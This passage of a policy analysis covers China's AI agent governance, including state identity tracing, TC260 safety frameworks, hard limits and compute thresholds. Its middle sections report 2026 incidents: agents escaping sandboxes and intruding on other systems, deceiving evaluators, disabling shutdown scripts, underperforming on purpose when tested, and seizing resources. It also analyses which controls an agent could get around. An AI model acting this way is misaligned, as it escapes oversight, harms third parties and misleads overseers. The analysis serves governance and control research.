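They also compare their design with threshold cryptography, in which several parties hold shares of a key and enough of them must cooperate to run a trace. They concede that this would resist abuse better, but they don't use it because it would mean rebuilding the national identity service and because the state would in practice appoint the key holders anyway. The second reason has some force, since a government that can give orders to every key holder can obtain every share. The same reasoning also counts against relying on two agencies of the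 same government.

The split may be weaker in practice than on paper. He et al. treat the tracing authority as separate from both agencies, but in an ordinary fraud case the investigators would usually be police, who belong to the ministry that holds the names. They would then need to send a request to only one outside body, SIC.

Detecting misuse would be difficult. Each agency can log its own step, but no body can currently combine the logs to see a complete trace, because that body would then hold both halves. The system does not notify the person identified. He and colleagues argue that two separate sets of records would leave evidence of systematic abuse, but this is true only if someone has the power to read both. They recommend an independent oversight body, regular reviews of who may order a trace, and published statistics, but the system they describe includes none of these.

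SIC can also block a person's agents without knowing the person's name. Once a credential is revoked, gateways that require proof reject it at the agent's next call. This could cut off all of the swindler's agents, whereas a platform alone could ban only one while the swindler linked another. SIC has the technical ability to do this alone, but its procedures require a formal request from an authorised government agency. He and colleagues have not settled which agencies qualify or how a blocked person could appeal. A mistaken block could do more damage than a mistaken trace to someone whose business runs on agents.

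This is the clearest case so far of a state-run component in an AI system's path. It affects only those who opt in, since no law yet requires anyone to link an agent.

### Launch and measurement

He and colleagues reported in July that the system was in internal testing, with a public launch due in the third quarter of 2026. No launch appears to have been announced by early December. It may have been delayed, or it may have happened without an announcement.

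No usage figures are public either. The paper contains none by design, but it lists what a later version should report:

- the number of agents and people in the system
- the hardest part of getting people to link agents
- the number of cases of misuse
- the number of times the authorities used the tracing mechanism
- at least one honest account of a failure

The authors commit in advance not to treat a low number of traces as proof of success, because it could also mean that hardly anyone uses the system. This rule is sensible, but the state controls the release of some of these numbers, and the authors say they may publish ranges or withhold figures altogether.

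The available figures describe other things. The 2,000 codes issued in July belong to the GB/Z series, and He and colleagues do not explain how CNNIC's addresses relate to those codes. The national online identity app had 16 million downloads at its launch in July 2025, according to TechNode's *China rolls out national online ID card platform* (2025), but its users are people verifying their own identities, which does not require an agent.

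Other Chinese organisations run identity schemes. CAICT has opened its own agent identifier and identity network to the public, according to the Securities Times. In April 2026, CAICT and a Malaysian company launched a blockchain-based identity platform for agents, described in Zetrix AI's *Zetrix, CAICT's Astron Unveil Blockchain-AI Trust Layer for Agentic AI Ecosystem* (2026). Until the authorities choose among these schemes or connect them, a business may have to support several, a burden that national standards should remove.

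### Accountability and surveillance

Calls for traceable agents also come from outside China. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list "traceable identity" as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents, in a companion to the Singapore Consensus, a report on research priorities for AI safety. Singapore's government organised the meeting behind it, and the contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Huawei and ByteDance. The principle is non-binding expert advice. Western commercial identity products go further in one respect, since He and colleagues find that their vendors treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement and let the operator see who is behind each agent.

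The Chinese design protects people from companies better than those products do. A booking platform that never receives a name cannot sell it or lose it in a breach. SIC holds the agent records and the MPS service holds the names, so breaching only one of them would not show which name belongs to which agent.

The protection is weaker for an agent that does everyday errands. To book a flight, the travel agent has to give the airline the traveller's ID number, which lets the airline attach a name to the agent's address. The address is the same everywhere, so companies that share records could follow the agent from one service to another. He and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's behaviour can reveal its owner in this way.

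The design offers little protection against the state beyond procedural requirements. SIC can see all the agents linked to one person as a single profile, and one more disclosure reveals the person's name. Every participating service also builds up records that an investigator can demand. A government could already compel a platform to name a user, but the new layer would let it connect a person's agents across many platforms from one starting point.

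The underlying human identity system has drawn the same criticism. *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (Lemos, 2025) reports that the authorities presented the national online identity as a way to reduce the personal data that companies collect, while privacy and digital rights activists saw it as an increase in government control. Both can be right, because reducing the data companies hold does not limit the body that keeps the master list.

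He and colleagues argue that no major jurisdiction allows wholly untraceable financial or contractual activity at scale, so the choice is how to restrain tracing. They consider a system like theirs appropriate if the agents' acts have legal consequences, companies threaten the user more than the state does, and courts credibly restrain the tracing authority. They advise against deploying it where courts do not restrain that authority. They decline to say whether China meets these conditions, calling this a legal question beyond their expertise. Declining is honest, but it means they offer no defence of the system on the condition they call decisive.

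They also rely on the fact that linking an agent is voluntary, and say that the test must be applied again if legislators require it. Linking could also stop being voluntary in practice if so many banks and platforms demanded proof of it that an unlinked agent would be of little use. A mandatory GB/Z identity code would not by itself force anyone to use the SIC system, since a code can identify an agent without a link to the police ministry's records. But it would make such a link easier to demand.

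### Separate agent networks

Wilcox predicts that agents inside and outside China will be unable to work together. He points out that Document No. 121 calls for a communication protocol and mentions neither MCP nor A2A. In the phrase he quotes, 自主智能体通信协议, the word 自主 could mean either that the agents are autonomous or that the protocol is home-grown. Wilcox translates it as "autonomous", but his argument relies on the "home-grown" reading. He may still be right about the document's intention, since SESEC reports that the GB/Z series introduces a domestic protocol, the Agent Interconnection Protocols (AIP).

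Other evidence suggests that China is not breaking fully with foreign standards. The connector that SIC distributes is itself an MCP server, and the credentials follow W3C standards, so the most official part of the Chinese system relies on foreign standards. Chang also relies on W3C standards and co-chairs a W3C group on agent protocols. Chinese engineers are taking proposals to international bodies as well. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), from China Telecom, a Beijing university and two other Chinese organisations, submitted a draft, *Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suite*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. Such drafts have no official standing, but engineers who wanted a closed national network would have little reason to write one.

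China also hopes other countries will adopt its standards. Lin and Zhang report plans for English, Russian and Arabic versions of the GB/Z series and for cooperation with Southeast Asian countries. If enough countries adopted the series, two large networks could form, with some countries having to support both.

Translation software can usually handle different message formats, but identity is harder because it depends on trust in the issuer. If a hotel in Singapore lost money to an agent registered in China, the hotel might hold a perfect signed record, but the Singapore police could not compel SIC to reveal the reference. He and colleagues note that no agreements on mutual recognition of agent identities exist. They predict that countries whose courts restrain the state will, and should, refuse tracing requests from countries whose courts do not, unless a request meets the refusing country's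 standards of due process. The agent economy would then split between these two groups of countries, even if every agent used the same protocol.

*China Is Writing the Rules for Global AI Agent Interoperability* (Nair, 2026) reports that in July 2026 China proposed a voluntary global initiative on trust and connection between agents, which includes mutual recognition of digital identity. A government that accepted Chinese agent identities would need some assurance about how China traces them, which a common code format does not provide.

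## Loss of control: safety frameworks and mandatory standards

Identity codes and verified owners restrain an agent only when it uses services that check them. An agent that gets around the checks poses a different problem, which Chinese documents call 失控 ("loss of control"). In its full sense, the term means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

Chinese writing has no established definition of "loss of control" for AI, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. In general use, the Chinese term covers both a system that stops following its rules or people's wishes and people's loss of the ability to manage it. An AI travel agent that books ten rooms instead of one is out of control in the first sense, but the traveller can still switch it off. The May 2026 policy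 lists "loss of operational control" beside privacy leaks and system vulnerabilities, which suggests the phrase means a malfunction of this kind.

China's leaders usually mean something more serious. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures to keep AI "always under human control". The most concrete commitment is narrower. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. These statements are collected in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American institute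 that has long warned of human extinction from AI and has reason to look for signs that China would cooperate.

### Versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the safety framework

TC260 gives technical advice on these risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it writes under the CAC's guidance. TC260 has published a version every September since 2024. None of the three is binding, and each pairs types of risk with technical countermeasures and wider governance measures.

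TC260 released the first, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, on 9 September 2024 to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal from the year before. The framework treated loss of control as a distant possibility. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, it said it could not be ruled out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

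Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Lin (2025) reported in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that research organisations and leading companies had helped to draft it. The scenario now began with a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in the AI's intelligence, and the committee added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

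An appendix to the second version also recommends a human control system at critical stages, so that people "retain the final decision-making authority" (quoted in Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). For "extreme situations", the committee suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker in the usual sense trips automatically when something passes a limit, while one-click control lets a person override the system with a single command. A developer who followed this advice would still have to decide who can give that command and whether the AI can interfere with it.

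### The 2026 incidents and version 3.0

In July 2026, agents OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity exercise escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The UN's independent scientific panel on AI made the case the subject of its first thematic brief, on 21 September. According to *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the brief, the agents also deceived the people evaluating them and tried to hide that they had cheated. Kimi K3 bypassed the British testing sandbox in August. Public accounts of that case are less detailed and don't describe an intrusion into another organisation.

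HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026), a report from the Shanghai conference, lists smaller incidents since the start of the year in which agents changed system permissions at night, used servers to mine cryptocurrency without engineers' knowledge, and emptied a safety manager's personal mailbox. HK01 describes such cases as no longer rare, but it gives no names or dates, so they are hard to check.

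On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes and safety boundaries and attack real external production systems, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The next version of the framework came out on 14 September.

In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), loss of control is no longer only a scenario about the future. A box on unexpected autonomous behaviour cites industry reports of three kinds of event:

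- Models told to shut down kept working, in some cases by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Models that noticed they were under evaluation performed worse on purpose, or concealed what they had done, to get a better result.
- Models trying to raise their test scores used flaws in the test environment to break out of isolation and enter real systems.

The third item resembles the OpenAI case, though the box names no company. The committee concludes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt AI and makes safety tests less valid. In the preface, it says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate and that people should watch whether this will exceed their ability to foresee and control it.

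The principle on loss of control now singles out agents whose behaviour gets out of control. The rest of it closely follows Xi's speech two months earlier, including the four systems he asked for (laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response) and the aim that AI should always remain under human control. This quick adoption of political language in a technical document is clearer evidence of the committee's loyalty to the leadership's wording than of a change in engineering advice.

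The engineering advice is mostly in an appendix on managing risks from agents. A commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews (2026) compares the advice to personnel management, with an organisation hiring an agent, delegating authority to it, approving its major decisions and taking back its keys when it leaves. The table puts these measures beside those in version 2.0 and applies them to the travel agent.

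| Measure | In the frameworks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on permissions | 3.0: a unique identity for each agent and the least privilege its task needs | The agent can see hotel prices but not the traveller's work email |
| Human takeover | 2.0: people decide at critical stages; 3.0: people approve high-risk operations | The traveller approves a non-refundable fare |
| Emergency stop | 2.0: circuit breakers and one-click control | The provider halts every copy of the agent after a burst of strange bookings |
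| Isolation and monitoring | 3.0: sandbox isolation and real-time monitoring, with a warning about what happens when they are weak | The agent opens unknown web pages in a sealed browser |
| Retirement | 3.0: revoke credentials and clear leftover processes | The old agent can no longer log in after the traveller replaces it |

The warning about isolation and monitoring appears in a second box, on cyberattacks. Agents now have permission to use networks, run programs and handle files. If the behavioural limits, sandbox and monitoring are all inadequate, a flaw in the model's reasoning can lead directly to a real operation. An agent could attack a system while pursuing a legitimate task, even though nobody asked it to.

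TC260 wants companies to build safety into each stage of a product, from design to withdrawal. 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, describes a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, said China still lacked regular professional testing to detect polluted training data and backdoors in open-source components and to measure the strength of guardrails. Regulators would need the guardrail tests to know whether a company had followed much of the framework's advice.

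It's also unclear how much Chinese companies care about loss of control. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the conference where Xi spoke. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found that AI labs treated safety as a matter of compliance and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. His sources are anonymous, and he spoke to them before the CAC official's warning and the new framework. If he is right about the labs, the measures in the table will have little effect unless regulators make them compulsory.

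### From recommendation to requirement

Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products, in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). A recommendation in it usually needs several more steps before a company has to obey it:

1. TC260 or another body plans the standards needed to carry out the framework.
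2. A drafting group turns the advice into requirements that a tester can check.
3. The standards authorities issue the result as a recommended or a mandatory standard.
4. If it is mandatory, the Standardization Law bars companies from making, selling or importing products that fail it.

The second step takes the most work. "Least privilege" is good advice, but it is not specific enough to pass or fail. A usable requirement might be that an agent with permission to search for hotels cannot open the payment page. A tester could then give the agent 200 search tasks, some containing hostile instructions, and count its attempts to pay. This example is invented, but a real standard would need to specify the same kinds of details.

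The early steps can go quickly. TC260 published a draft plan of AI safety standards in January 2025, four months after version 1.0. Ten days after version 2.0, it asked organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by the system's level of intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would with similar guidance. They cite the standards for labelling AI-generated content, which have already taken effect, but the example is imperfect because the deep synthesis rules required labels before the first framework existed.

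### The automated-driving standard

Regulation of automated driving is further along. On 4 August 2026 the industry ministry announced a mandatory national standard for it, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The standard is an example of a binding Chinese rule on an autonomous system, though it did not grow out of TC260's frameworks.

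The standard applies to passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4 of automation, except for automated parking systems. A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions, but the person in the driving seat must take over when the car signals them to. A Level 4 car must drive without that help within the conditions it was designed for.

Manufacturers must have safety procedures that cover the vehicle's whole life. They must also show that the system can handle the continuous task of driving, and use simulation, field tests and road tests during development and verification. Simulation can safely repeat a dangerous event, such as a child running into the road, thousands of times, but the results are only as good as the simulated traffic. Field tests use a real car in controlled surroundings. Road tests expose the car to unplanned events, but it may travel a great distance without meeting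 a rare emergency. None of the three can therefore replace the others.

The standard also covers how the car communicates with its user and what it must tell them, so that they don't misuse it. A Level 3 car must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over.

Some of these rules prescribe design features, such as driver monitoring, while the rules on driving ability require a result. The state decides which vehicles can enter the market, and the ministry says it will strengthen that control, but no state system intervenes while a car is driving.

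The monitoring rule requires the carmaker to treat the driver as a part of the safety system that can fail. The May 2026 policy on agents gives users the final say over an agent but includes no check on whether they are paying attention when they exercise it. A comparable monitoring rule for the travel agent might require the payment app to detect that someone has approved 14 requests in two minutes, and to pause before accepting another.

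### The draft standard for AI agents

China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to Outlook India. Very few other details are public as of early December 2026.

| | Automated driving | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4, without automated parking | AI agent safety; no detailed scope announced |
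| Body in charge | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | None named publicly |
| Stage | Released in August 2026 | Drafting had begun by mid-September 2026 |
| Timetable | In force from 1 July 2027 | None announced |
| Tests | Simulation, field and road | None announced |

Either TC260 or the industry ministry's AI committee could plausibly lead the work, since both write AI standards. The project seems separate from the plan to make the GB/Z identity codes mandatory, since a safety standard would govern what an agent is able to do.

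Agents will be harder to regulate through mandatory standards than vehicles, because a standard would first have to define which software counts as an agent, while the meaning of "goods vehicle" is already well understood.

A car also has a manufacturer, and the ministry controls its entry to the market. OpenClaw reached Chinese users as a free download, and a mandatory standard would be hard to enforce against volunteers who write code abroad. Regulators could instead place the duty on phone makers, app stores and cloud companies, since they can reach these businesses, which already control what runs on their systems. That duty would mostly not cover agents that people run on their own computers.

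Testing is the hardest part. TC260 reports that some AI models behave differently when they detect a test, so an agent might respect its permissions during an inspection and ignore them later. A sound standard would therefore test the controls around the model as well as the model itself. For example, an inspector could assume that the model is hostile, instruct it to exceed its permissions, and check whether other controls stop it.

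Software updates complicate this further. According to HK01, Jeff Wu, a research engineer at the American AI company Anthropic, pointed out in Shanghai that human drivers never all swerve into pedestrians at once, whereas one update could cause a mass failure within moments. The driving standard addresses this with duties that last for the product's whole life. An agent standard would need something similar, because providers can replace the underlying model overnight.

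### The argument from hard limits

On 14 September, the day version 3.0 appeared, a China Daily editorial called American AI leaders' appeals to moderate development a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, Channel NewsAsia reported. A foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering" the same day. The next day he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Chinese policymakers generally see AI as powerful but governable, and favour controlling it over slowing it down.

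According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts believe that people can cap an agent's compute, spending and access, and can switch it off. This view gives this confidence a technical basis. It assumes that an agent needs such resources to do serious damage and that people supply all of them. The compute cap limits what an agent uses while it runs, whereas a training threshold applies to the compute used to train its model.

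An AI travel agent with a spending cap of 2,000 yuan cannot empty a bank account holding 100,000 as long as the cap works, however badly its model reasons. Such a limit doesn't depend on anyone understanding the model, which is a great advantage while researchers cannot explain much of what models do.

The premise that people supply everything an agent uses is weak. The agents that HK01 describes took server capacity that nobody had given them, and OpenAI's agents went beyond their restricted access. Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua University, concluded at a forum in Singapore on 24 September that a model or agent may break its limits even if its makers never gave it the permissions, Lianhe Zaobao reported. He added that it can cause damage without malice, by trying to finish its task.

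A hard limit therefore binds an agent only if it is enforced at a point the agent cannot alter, and each of the four can be implemented with or without that protection.

| Limit | Where the agent might reach it | Where it would be safer | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute quota | A setting on the server where the agent runs | The cloud company's own allocation system | Work on servers the agent has broken into |
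| Credit ceiling | An instruction to the model | The bank or payment company | Harm that costs nothing, such as deleting files |
| Access permissions | An account whose settings the agent can change | The service that holds the data | Entry through a flaw in that service |
| Shutdown | A script in the agent's own environment | The operator of the hardware | Acts completed before anyone noticed |

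The models that disabled their shutdown scripts illustrate the last row. The script was a file that the model could edit, and a shutdown command from the hardware operator would have been much harder to resist. A sandbox is a difficult case because the agent works inside it all the time and can look for flaws. It is still worth having, but if it is the only barrier, the agent may be able to get around it.

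The state identity layer would put one such point outside the agent, because nothing on the agent's machine can restore a revoked credential. It would work only at services that check the credential.

Caps on individual agents also don't prevent large combined spending. If 10,000 agents each have a cap of 2,000 yuan, together they can spend 20 million yuan without breaking any rule. A bank could set a second cap on all payments from one provider's agents, but it would first need to identify those payments.

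Shutdown also requires someone to know when to use it. For that reason, the UN panel's account of agents that deceived their evaluators matters more here than the escape itself. An operator who receives false reports may leave a dangerous system running, so monitoring also needs evidence that the agent cannot edit, such as the network provider's own record of the agent's connections. The May policy's work on detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour would also need such evidence.

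Even when an off switch works, using it can cause harm. Stopping an AI travel agent means someone misses a weekend away, but the government also wants agents to dispatch electricity and help diagnose disease. Operators will hesitate to switch off a system that a city depends on, especially if they aren't sure anything is wrong. Weng's proposal for a basic offline version of critical systems is therefore important, because a fallback makes it practical to shut the main system down.

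Public accounts of the 2026 OpenAI and Kimi K3 incidents describe failures of isolation, and none reports a system that its operators couldn't shut down. The incidents therefore don't show that people have lost the ability to stop AI agents. The argument from hard limits still gives reason to expect that people can contain today's agents when several independent parties each control a limit. He Ruimin, the Singapore government's chief AI officer, similarly argued at the Singapore forum for using several layers of protection, since each has holes.

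Architecture-level control is weaker where one party controls every limit. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware sets the quota, grants the permissions and controls the switch. If that person is careless or malicious, the bank and the services the agent contacts may be the only parties left that can enforce limits.

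## Training compute: thresholds and chip controls

A rule on training compute applies during a model's development, before anyone connects the model to an email or bank account. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can ignore most design rules, but the model's original developer is usually a large company with a data centre that is hard to hide.

### Why regulators chose compute

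Regulators would rather act on what a model can do, but developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, or even after releasing it, as Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. By then someone may have stolen the model. Compute is known earlier, because the developer has to plan the training run and reserve the chips. It has also been a fair guide to performance. Researchers found "scaling laws" that relate a model's prediction error to the compute and data used to train it, so companies could roughly forecast how well a larger model would perform before paying for it.

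*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. It is detectable, since a large training run needs a lot of equipment and power; excludable, since a government can deny someone the chips; and quantifiable, since engineers can count operations. Compute also has few suppliers. Belfield finds that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the nuclear-related goods controlled by an international suppliers' group. He expected regulators to need to monitor only five to ten companies, all rich enough to absorb the cost of compliance.

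In practice regulators mostly rely on developers to report their own training compute. As of April 2026 neither the EU nor the United States had an independent way to check these reports, according to Ansari's hardware paper. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Software that analyses such data has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who disguises the work. Power consumption reveals a large data centre but not whether it is training a model or simulating the climate. Tamper-resistant counters inside the chips would provide better evidence, but by one estimate they could take up to four years to develop and four more to reach enough chips.

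### Thresholds and the duties they trigger

Four laws and orders illustrate how governments have used thresholds:

| Rule | Training compute | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 FLOP | Duties apply since August 2025 | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 | Report training runs and safety test results to the government |
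| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP or more, with further conditions | In force since January 2026 | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life |

The EU presumes that a model trained with compute above its threshold poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a planned run will cross it, and may then argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only clear cut-off a small regulator can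 apply to a large field.

In California, developers above the compute threshold with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A similar New York law with the same compute figure is due to take effect in January 2027.

The revoked US order had a separate reporting threshold for data centres able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, the peak output of about 100,000 chips performing 10^15 operations a second each. The government would therefore have known about these data centres before anyone used them to train a model.

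### An estimate for one model

Engineers use a simple formula to estimate the compute of an ordinary language model's main training run, known as pretraining:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. To make a prediction for each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working back through the network to correct the weights takes about twice as many operations, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

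Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the amount that Caputo reports for leading models:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 63 percent of the EU threshold and about 6 percent of the Californian one. With 10,000 chips that each complete 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run would take about 15 days. A model trained on the same data would cross the EU threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

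The model is still subject to some EU rules. Under Recital 98 of the EU AI Act, a model counts as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by certain methods. The developer therefore has some basic duties, such as documenting the model, but not the duties on systemic risk.

The formula overstates the compute of many newer models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. *仅靠模型突破成就不了AI大产业* (Zhu and Jiang, 2026) describes Kimi K3, the model that bypassed the British sandbox, as one of these models, with 2.8 trillion parameters. If Moonshot had trained it on 15 trillion tokens and every token had used every parameter, training would have taken 2.5 × 10^26 operations. If each token had used 3 percent of the parameters, the total would have been 7.6 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. The token count and the 3 percent are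 illustrative assumptions, but they show why a model's advertised size is a poor guide to its training compute.

### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

Suppose one company offers the 70-billion-parameter model as a chatbot that suggests places to visit in Chengdu, and another connects an identical copy to a payment account and lets it book trips there. The table also includes a chatbot built on a model five times as large.

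| Product | Training compute | EU systemic-risk threshold | Rule on payment rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below | Nothing to limit |
| Agent that can pay, same model | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below | Spending cap, confirmation, log |
| Chatbot, 350 billion parameters | 3.2 × 10^25 | Above | Nothing to limit |

The threshold treats the first two products the same, although only the agent can lose the traveller's money. If the same model were above the threshold, its developer would have to test it and report incidents, and might well examine how it behaves when using tools. These duties would still fall on the model's developer, who may have no control over the spending cap that another company sets.

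In the last row, the threshold has the advantage. A very capable chatbot could help someone design a weapon or write code to attack a computer network without holding any permissions. A rule on payment rights would not prevent that, whereas a threshold at least obliges someone to test for it. Chinese filing would examine both chatbots' answers, but its present question bank covers content and has no tests for biological or chemical weapons.

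The comparison also makes China's controls look stronger than they are, because the EU threshold is binding law, while the three classes of decision that would govern the agent's payments come from a policy without penalties.

### Chip export controls

The United States also uses compute to limit who can build advanced AI. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. The restrictions depend on the chip's performance and the buyer's identity. They apply whether or not a training run takes place, and the buyer can't satisfy them by testing its models or reporting incidents. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, including the most advanced lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML.

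A compute threshold lets a developer train a large model if it accepts the duties that apply above the threshold, while an export control is meant to prevent the training whether or not the model would be safe. Export controls therefore resemble a trade embargo more than safety regulation, even when their supporters give safety reasons for them. Belfield would combine the two approaches by making access to chips conditional on accepting oversight, first for companies and eventually for countries.

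The controls depend on knowing where chips go after the sale. Ansari's hardware paper identifies three things they need but do not provide: a way to check who uses the chips, a way to detect smuggling through other countries, and a way to stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power in the cloud. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill on such cloud rentals, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊*.

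US chip export policy has also changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration divided the world into three tiers and, according to Caputo, limited most countries in the middle tier to 50,000 advanced chips a year. The Trump administration withdrew that scheme in May 2025. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the controls had allowed, to approved customers in China.

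Chinese companies have trained large models on domestic chips. On 30 June 2026 the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters trained entirely on Chinese accelerators, using more than 50,000 of them (Trivium China, 2026). The controls therefore don't prevent large training runs in China, but they may still hinder them, since Meituan might have finished sooner or more cheaply with American chips.

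The chip shortage also limits how much companies can run their models after training. On 19 July, Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions to Kimi K3 because demand over the previous 48 hours had nearly reached the limit of its computing capacity. Zhu and Jiang, engineers at a state research institute for the industrial internet, blame restricted supplies of high-end chips, among other things, but say the company may also have misjudged demand. Chip controls thus slow agents as well as training, and they affect useful and dangerous agents equally.

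### Efficiency, later training and compute at run time

The case for thresholds depends on a steady link between training compute and ability, and that link is weakening. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at about 400 percent a year. If that means a fivefold gain, matching a model that takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train this year will take 6 × 10^24 next year, which is below the EU threshold.

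Meanwhile, training compute for the most advanced systems has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari's hardware paper. At that pace it grows from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months, so a threshold that covers only the leading models today will soon cover ordinary ones. Ball objects that it will eventually cover smaller firms that lack the means to comply.

Rising training budgets are a reason to raise the threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 and review the figure periodically. That would keep the group of regulated companies small, but it would exempt models that match last year's leader using less compute. The exemption matters little if regulators want early warning of new abilities, because they will already have seen those abilities in last year's leader. But if they want to keep a dangerous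 ability out of circulation, the exempted models matter as much as the leader.

Training after the main run also improves models a lot. "Reasoning" models learn through extensive reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a problem. Ball points out that thresholds written before this method appeared missed models that were plainly at the frontier. Caputo thinks the EU's term "cumulative" compute would have to be stretched considerably to cover these models.

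That objection looks weaker given the Act's recitals, which count fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data toward the total. California's law expressly includes reinforcement learning. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model spent a further 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP on such training, the total would be 1.01 × 10^25 and the EU duties would begin. Counting becomes harder if a model keeps learning after release, as some researchers intend, because there is no finished run to measure.

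The most serious gap in training-compute thresholds is the compute used while a model is running. A model can give a better answer without further training by trying a problem many times or reasoning for longer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustrative case in which an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training needs only 10^24 if the model uses more compute at run time. Software that gives a model tools and memory has a similar effect, and no threshold counts it.

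A second threshold, for the compute used to run a model, would be difficult to set because a large total could come from one very hard problem or from many ordinary tasks. The 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it reads or writes, so an AI travel agent that uses 200,000 tokens to plan a weekend trip needs 2.8 × 10^16 FLOP. About 225 million such trips would take as much compute as the training run. No single trip would stand out, but a service that planned a million a day would exceed the compute used to train the model in under eight months.

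Most of the critics would keep thresholds. Ansari's *Beyond Training* treats them as a useful first screen for choosing which models to examine, after which regulators should test what the models can do and watch how people use them. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, because companies change more slowly and the rules could then cover all of a firm's models and its internal practices. The revenue test in California's law is a small step in that direction.

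Controls at run time also have weaknesses. *Beyond Training* assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI while it runs, and finds that 15 already rest on technology in commercial use. They work against an ordinary user when the company running the model cooperates, but none is adequate if that company has the resources of a state and wants to evade them. Fine-tuning can also remove restrictions inside the model, though controls on an outside platform may survive. Similarly, limits outside an agent's reach have proved more dependable than those within it. Ansari made the ratings himself and a colleague checked only seven, so the count of 15 is rough.

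### Do China's rules suit the change?

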